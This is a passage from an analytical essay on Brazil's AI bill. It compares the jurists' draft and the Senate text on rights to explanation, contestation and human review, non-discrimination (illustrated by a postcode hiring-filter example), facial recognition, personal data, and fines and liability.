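| Contestation and review | Article 9: any system, if the effect is significant | Article 6(II): high-risk systems only, with no test of effect |
| Human review | Article 10: any system, if the effect is significant | Article 6(III): decisions of high-risk systems only |
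| Final human decision where harm may be irreversible or threaten life | Article 11: any system | No equivalent among the rights; Article 8 requires human oversight of high-risk systems |

The new text is broader in one respect, since someone affected by a high-risk system no longer has to prove a significant effect. However, Article 6(III) provides for human review only of "decisions", while Article 6(II) also mentions recommendations and predictions. Rosa could contest the program's recommendation, but the agency might then argue that no human had to review it.

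The Senate text also weakens the impossibility test. Under its Article 8, an operator need not provide human oversight if this would require "disproportionate effort", though it must still take effective alternative measures. The exception covers oversight and does not expressly mention reviews that people request, but companies will surely try to use it for both. The right to human review is in any case subject to the context, the risk and the state of technology.

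In June 2024 Gomes rejected an amendment by Senator Izalci Lucas that would have confined the entire law to high-risk systems. The compromise text he presented on 28 November kept the rights to information, data protection and non-discrimination for everyone, but reserved explanation, contestation and human review for people affected by high-risk systems. He later said that amendments by Senators Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira had led to changes to Article 6 and to the scope of the law.

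Gomes's two main reasons were that heavier duties should follow higher risk and that dropping "relevant legal effects" as a criterion would give companies more legal certainty. These reasons have some merit. A company can check whether its product is on a list before selling it, but it cannot always foresee how much a result will matter to a particular customer. If the criterion stayed, a small firm might have to prepare for reviews that nobody requests.

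He also presented the new version as a move away from Europe's precautionary approach, but on this point it moves closer to Europe, since the EU's AI Act also limits its right to an explanation to high-risk systems. But European data protection law also lets people ask for human intervention in many fully automated decisions with serious effects, whatever the system's risk. Because of the veto, Brazilians affected by systems outside the high-risk list would have no such guarantee.

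If a program excluded a trader from an online marketplace, the jurists' rule would protect the trader, but the Senate text probably would not. In December Gomes accepted amendments that removed internet platforms' AI systems from the high-risk category, on the grounds that the wording was too general and the law must not threaten freedom of expression.

Ana may have lost her rights as well. The jurists put credit rating on their list, but in June Gomes rejected an amendment by Senator Alessandro Vieira to include it in the new list, and the December vote did not add it either. Unless regulators add credit rating or treat loans as an essential service, the bill would not require a bank to give her an explanation or a human review, even though much of the argument over automated decisions in Brazil has been about credit.

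A system's risk classification matters more when people's rights depend on it, but the Senate made classification less reliable. The draft required suppliers to assess the risk of every system before selling it or putting it into use, whereas the Senate text treats this assessment as good practice. The authorities can still demand an assessment or reclassify a system, but a person who wants a review may first have to argue about which risk category the system belongs in.

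According to Brasil de Fato, the senators removed most of the rules in the article on labour, including one that specifically ensured human review of automated decisions that affect workers. Senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho proposed amendments to guarantee this review for disciplinary penalties and dismissals. Gomes rejected both, arguing that the text already offered minimum guarantees and that the government should develop the policy further. A dismissed worker could still use Article 6, but only if the employer's system was high-risk.

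Some supporters of the original draft accepted the compromise. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) backed Gomes's November text two days before the committee voted. The organisation acknowledged setbacks for workers but thought the text sought a balance between innovation and fundamental rights, and it was alarmed by pressure from powerful industries. It may have preferred a narrower law to the risk of having none. In its 2025 proposals to the Chamber, the organisation left the high-risk limit in place and asked instead for affected people to have a say in impact assessments.

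The deputies could still change the limit. When they postponed their vote in June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that their text was unfinished and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

Two weeks later, on 23 June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on consumers and AI, in which Deputy David Soares had combined three earlier proposals. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that consumers could appeal against an automated decision, request review by a person and, subject to trade secrecy, ask for the criteria behind the decision. The examples include credit assessments and support for medical diagnosis. A doctor normally makes the final diagnosis, so the bill may also cover decisions that are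 not fully automated.

If it becomes law in this form, Ana would regain a right to human review even if credit rating stays off the high-risk list. Rosa would probably gain nothing, because a family that receives a state benefit is not buying a service. A worker who contests a dismissal would probably gain nothing either, because an employee is not the employer's customer.

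## Non-discrimination, personal data and the means of enforcement

Articles 7 to 11 of the draft help a person understand and challenge a single result, while Article 12 concerns how a system treats people compared with one another. It gives affected persons a right to fair and equal treatment and bans the deployment and use of AI systems that may discriminate. Unlike the rights to contestation and human review, this right applies whether or not the system's effect on the person is significant.

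### What counts as discrimination

Article 4 defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, in public or private life, whose purpose or effect is to deny or limit people's equal enjoyment of their rights because of personal characteristics. Its examples are geographic origin, race, colour or ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, age, disability, religion and political opinions, and courts could add others.

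The draft defines indirect discrimination as occurring when an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion disadvantages, or could disadvantage, members of a particular group, unless it has a reasonable and legitimate aim or justification in light of the right to equality and other fundamental rights. The draft does not separately define direct discrimination, which usually means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, as when a program deducts points from women.

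Pacheco wrote in his justification of the bill that these definitions come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had put into force by decree in January 2022. The convention covers race, colour, lineage and national or ethnic origin, and the jurists applied its wording to a longer list of characteristics. Congress had approved the convention by the majorities needed for a constitutional amendment, so an ordinary AI law could not validly offer less protection against racism.

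The LGPD already prohibits processing personal data for illegal or abusive discriminatory purposes, but a company that never meant to discriminate can argue that it had no such purpose. Under the draft, a discriminatory effect is enough to break the law, even if the company didn't intend it.

Article 12 still allows companies and public bodies to differentiate between people if their aims or justifications are "demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate". Banks could hardly lend without this exception, because socioeconomic class is on the list of characteristics and a bank has a good reason to ask whether Ana earns enough to repay a loan. The exception also leaves room for affirmative action. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, argued at a public hearing that purely formal equality preserves existing inequality and that some corrective bias may be necessary.

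Article 12 uses the word "demonstrated", which does not appear in the definition of indirect discrimination. This suggests that whoever uses the system has to prove the justification, not just offer a plausible one.

Read literally, the ban is too broad, because almost any system "may" discriminate. A court would probably ask for evidence of a real likelihood of discrimination. The draft sets no numerical test, but under the 1978 United States guidelines on hiring, a selection rate for a group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact.

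### A hiring filter that uses postcodes

Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs, half from Black people and half from white people. A program decides who gets an interview. It has no data on race, but it scores postcodes according to how long past employees from each district stayed in the job. The applicants come from two districts:

| District | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass |
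|---|---|---|
| North | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| South | 70 of 200 (35%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |
| Both | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The program treats Black and white applicants identically within each district, but white applicants are twice as likely to pass overall because most of the Black applicants live in the North.

Luiza, a Black applicant from the North, does not get an interview. She has to show that the postcode rule puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, but not that the company wanted to exclude Black people or knew her race. The two pass rates would be strong evidence, but only the company has them. An explanation under Article 8 should tell her that her postcode counted against her, though it need not include other people's results.

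She could use the census instead. If it shows that the North is mostly Black and the South mostly white, she can argue that the rule is capable of disadvantaging Black applicants, which is all the definition requires. She might also call the rule direct discrimination by geographic origin, but that argument is weaker because a postcode shows where she lives now, not necessarily where she comes from.

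With 1,000 applicants in each group, the company could not credibly attribute the gap to chance. If each group had only 20 applicants, and six white and three Black applicants passed, each group's pass rate would be unchanged, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 45% of the time.

A better reply is that the first shift starts at five in the morning, before the buses from the North begin to run. Punctuality is a legitimate aim, but a postcode is a poor guide to whether someone can arrive on time. Luiza may own a motorbike, and the company could ask applicants whether they can arrive by five. The draft does not expressly require companies to choose the least harmful method. But Article 3 makes proportionality between methods and aims a general principle, and a court could use it to reject the postcode rule.

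The company could also say that workers from the North really do leave sooner. Judging a person by the average of a group is called statistical discrimination, and Oliveira's *Discriminação Estatística e Inteligência Artificial* examines the bill as a response to it. The draft does not clearly settle whether an accurate average is enough to justify such a rule. The case against accepting it is strong, because the rule also rejects everyone from the North who would have stayed, and people from a district with bad transport may leave for reasons the company could fix.

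### What the commission heard about bias

The legal scholar Silvio Almeida cited a similar case at the hearing on bias on 12 May 2022, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Duke Power, an American electricity company, had used intelligence tests to decide whom to promote, and the US Supreme Court ruled against it in 1971. Almeida explained that the tests looked neutral but ignored the effects of segregated schooling, and he urged the commission to take indirect discrimination into account. He also wanted developers not only to refrain from discrimination but to show what they had done to prevent it.

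Tarcízio Silva, a researcher on algorithmic racism, described a "double opacity" in Brazil, where many people deny both that racism affects daily life and that technology affects society. In a survey he helped carry out of 113 Black technology specialists, respondents most often named the neglect of Black people's knowledge and contributions as a priority issue. Silva told the commission that its own membership was an example of this neglect. *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (2024), published by IRIS, a research institute on the internet and society, later made the same criticism, noting that none of the eighteen jurists was Afro-Brazilian.

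In its written contribution to the commission, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), IRIS had asked for principles that specifically address anti-racism. The jurists used the convention's definitions but kept the more general principles of non-discrimination, justice, equity and inclusion.

Some of the bias that speakers described would not clearly breach Article 12. Denise Carvalho, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reported on a study of three online image libraries. Searches for "family" returned white families by default, and showed Black women without a partner more often than white women. Such a search does not deny anyone a job or a loan, so it is hard to say which right it restricts. Article 12 also prohibits worsening people's vulnerability, and a lawyer would have to argue that the stereotype does this to Black women.

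Police use of facial recognition has much more serious effects. Bianca Kremer, a law professor who works with the digital rights group Coding Rights, cited a 2019 survey by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network that monitors public security. The survey found that 90.5% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black. In the 2022 census, about 56% of Brazilians described themselves as Black or brown, categories that Brazilian researchers usually combine.

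The figure is alarming, but it does not prove that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. In Bahia, where the police adopted the technology early, about 80% of residents are Black or brown. The software also looks for people on police lists, so even a perfectly accurate system would reproduce any racial imbalance in those lists. Separating these causes would require data on how often the software wrongly identified people of each race.

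Silva, Almeida and Jamila Venturini of the organisation Derechos Digitales called for a ban or a moratorium on at least some uses of facial recognition. The jurists chose strict conditions instead. Under Article 15, the police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it for an individual criminal case. The case would have to involve a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a person caught in the act. An official would have to check the match before anyone acted on it, which would help with wrong matches but not with the choice of whom to look for.

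### How suppliers and operators must correct bias

The heading above Article 12 refers to a right to have discriminatory bias corrected, but the article contains no procedure for obtaining a correction. Luiza could contest her own rejection under Article 9, but changing the program for everyone depends mainly on duties the draft imposes on suppliers and operators.

All of them must manage their data in ways that reduce and prevent discriminatory bias, and keep suitable separation between the data for training, testing and validation. This prevents a supplier from testing a program only on examples it has already learned. For high-risk systems, which include hiring programs, Article 20 adds several duties:

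- check whether the data leave out or misrepresent any groups, and whether human prejudice affected how people collected or labelled them;
- take corrective measures so that the system does not absorb and amplify existing social inequality;
- keep automatic records that can reveal discrimination while the system is in use;
- have an inclusive team design and develop the system, with diversity as a goal.

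The impact assessment for a high-risk system must also record tests for discriminatory effects. These records fill a gap that Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, a law professor at FGV in São Paulo, pointed out at the hearing. He said the information people can request under Article 20 of the LGPD does not include whether a company tested its system or tried to reduce bias, so an auditor may have little to examine.

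The duty to have an inclusive team is the vaguest of these, because the draft does not say how to judge whether a team is inclusive enough. Someone who grew up in the North might notice at once what the postcode rule would do, but a diverse team can still miss a problem, so measuring pass rates is more reliable.

Correction can also be the wrong goal. Kremer explained that bias can enter when developers choose a program's objective, collect the data or select the variables, and that its source is hard to find afterwards. Her example was Project Horus, which Microsoft and the Argentine province of Salta developed to predict teenage pregnancy five or six years ahead. It used data on more than 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, and its promoters claimed 86% accuracy. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found serious statistical errors and exaggerated results.

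Brazil tested Horus in the city of Campina Grande with data from social programmes. Kremer pointed out that the data covered poor girls but not boys or wealthier families. The government had no information on margins of error when Coding Rights asked.

More data would have made Horus more representative, but the system would still have labelled children as future mothers. Kremer wanted governments to ask first whether such a system should exist. The draft partly allows for this by requiring a public body to stop using a high-risk system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in an impact assessment. The draft has no equivalent rule for private companies, although the authority can suspend their systems as a penalty.

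### Personal data, including other people's

The sixth right, to privacy and the protection of personal data, has no section of its own in the second chapter and relies on the LGPD and other existing law. The draft also requires suppliers and operators to have a legal basis for processing personal data and to use as little of it as possible.

Article 9(1) restates two of the rights in Article 18 of the LGPD. People can have incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data corrected. They can also ask for unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully processed data to be anonymised, blocked or deleted. Article 9(1) does not repeat other rights in Article 18, such as moving data to another provider and withdrawing consent.

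The draft refers to data "used by artificial intelligence systems", not to personal data. The resident of the street with extra police patrols might therefore ask for a false crime count to be corrected, even though it is not about any identifiable person. But the same sentence of the draft refers to Article 18 of the LGPD, which protects only people's own data. A court would probably follow the LGPD, and the resident would then have to rely on the right to contest a prediction.

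Luiza has a different problem. Her postcode is personal data, and it is correct. The harm comes from what the program learned about former employees from the North, whose data she cannot correct or delete. Even if she persuaded the company to delete her application, the postcode rule would remain.

Aranha raised this problem at the hearing. She said that people used to lose credit because of something they had done, whereas an algorithm may refuse them credit because they resemble a group. The law prohibits discrimination on particular grounds, but the person refused may not know which ground mattered. She asked the panel what to do, but the sound failed before anyone could answer properly. Article 12 partly addresses the problem, since Luiza can object to the rule's effect on Black applicants without objecting to any item of data.

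### Testing for racial bias without data on race

A company that has never recorded applicants' race cannot calculate the 15% and 30% pass rates directly. If it does record race, it holds sensitive data, which the LGPD allows it to process only under stricter conditions. Article 12 lists the use of sensitive data as a possible source of discrimination, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to collect none. That would protect applicants from a program that uses race openly, but it would make indirect discrimination harder to detect.

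The LGPD allows the processing of sensitive data without consent when a legal duty makes it indispensable. The company could argue that the draft's duties to prevent bias meet this condition, though those duties do not mention data on race. The EU's AI Act expressly permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict safeguards, and a similar provision would have improved the Brazilian draft.

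Since 2023, Brazilian law has required employers to record the race that their workers declare, but these records do not cover the people a filter rejected. The company could invite all applicants to declare their race, and share the answers only with an auditor, not with the recruiters or the program. If few people answer, the company could estimate the gap from the census. In the invented example, the districts' racial composition and pass rates are enough to calculate both figures. The estimate would be wrong if applicants differed from their neighbours, or if the program also used schools or names.

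Article 21 of the draft prohibits public bodies that use biometric systems from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. This sensibly stops the police from searching a crowd by race, but read literally, it also stops them from measuring whether their cameras misidentify Black people more often than others. The supplier could test the software before selling it, but good results on studio photographs may not hold on a badly lit street. The ban needs an exception for independent testing.

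### Complaints, fines and compensation

Luiza would normally complain to the company first. If it did not resolve the complaint within a period set by regulation, she could petition the authority that the government would designate to enforce the law. The draft provides for such petitions only against operators, but the authority can also investigate and punish suppliers. Venturini had told the hearing that the lack of an administrative appeal overburdened the courts during the pandemic, when an algorithm decided who received emergency aid.

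The authority can issue a warning, publicise the infringement, suspend a system or prohibit the processing of particular databases. It can also impose a fine of up to R$50 million per infringement, but a private company's fine may not exceed 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. A company with a turnover of R$500 million can therefore be fined up to R$10 million, while one with a turnover of R$10 billion can be fined up to R$50 million, or 0.5% of its turnover. The LGPD sets the same limits.

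The draft does not explain how to count infringements. If the postcode filter is one infringement, a very large employer might treat the maximum fine as a business cost. If each rejected applicant is a separate infringement, the total could be enormous. The threat of suspending the program may be more effective, because the employer would have to replace it.

Fines do not compensate Luiza. She can sue on her own, or an association, public defender or public prosecutor can bring a collective action. Her own loss is hard to prove because an interview might not have led to a job. If the company hires one in ten of the people it interviews, equal pass rates of 30% would have given the Black applicants 150 more interviews and about 15 more jobs, but nobody can say which applicants would have got them. A collective action suits this kind of harm, and a prosecutor is better placed than Luiza to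 obtain the company's records.

Article 27 requires a supplier or operator that causes damage to repair it in full, however autonomous the system is. For high-risk systems liability is strict, so the victim does not have to prove fault. For other systems the law presumes fault, and the company has to disprove it. Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records that Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of the industry association P&D Brasil asked at a hearing on 29 April 2022 for liability to depend on risk. The jurists accepted the idea but placed the burden of proof on companies even where the risk is low.

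A company with a low-risk system can defend itself by showing that it tested for bias and corrected what it found. Luiza's case involves a high-risk system, so careful testing would not excuse the company from paying for damage, although it could reduce a fine. Strict liability removes the question of fault, but the company could still argue that its postcode rule was justified and therefore not discriminatory.

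Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems are each liable only for their share of the damage. If the company bought the filter, Luiza may face an argument over whether the supplier's design or the company's settings caused her rejection. Ana is better protected because a bank's customer is a consumer, and the draft preserves the consumer code's rule of strict and joint liability, as Mendes explained in the Senado Federal transcript of 1 December 2022. Ana could claim the full amount from any one of the companies liable under the code and leave them to divide the cost.
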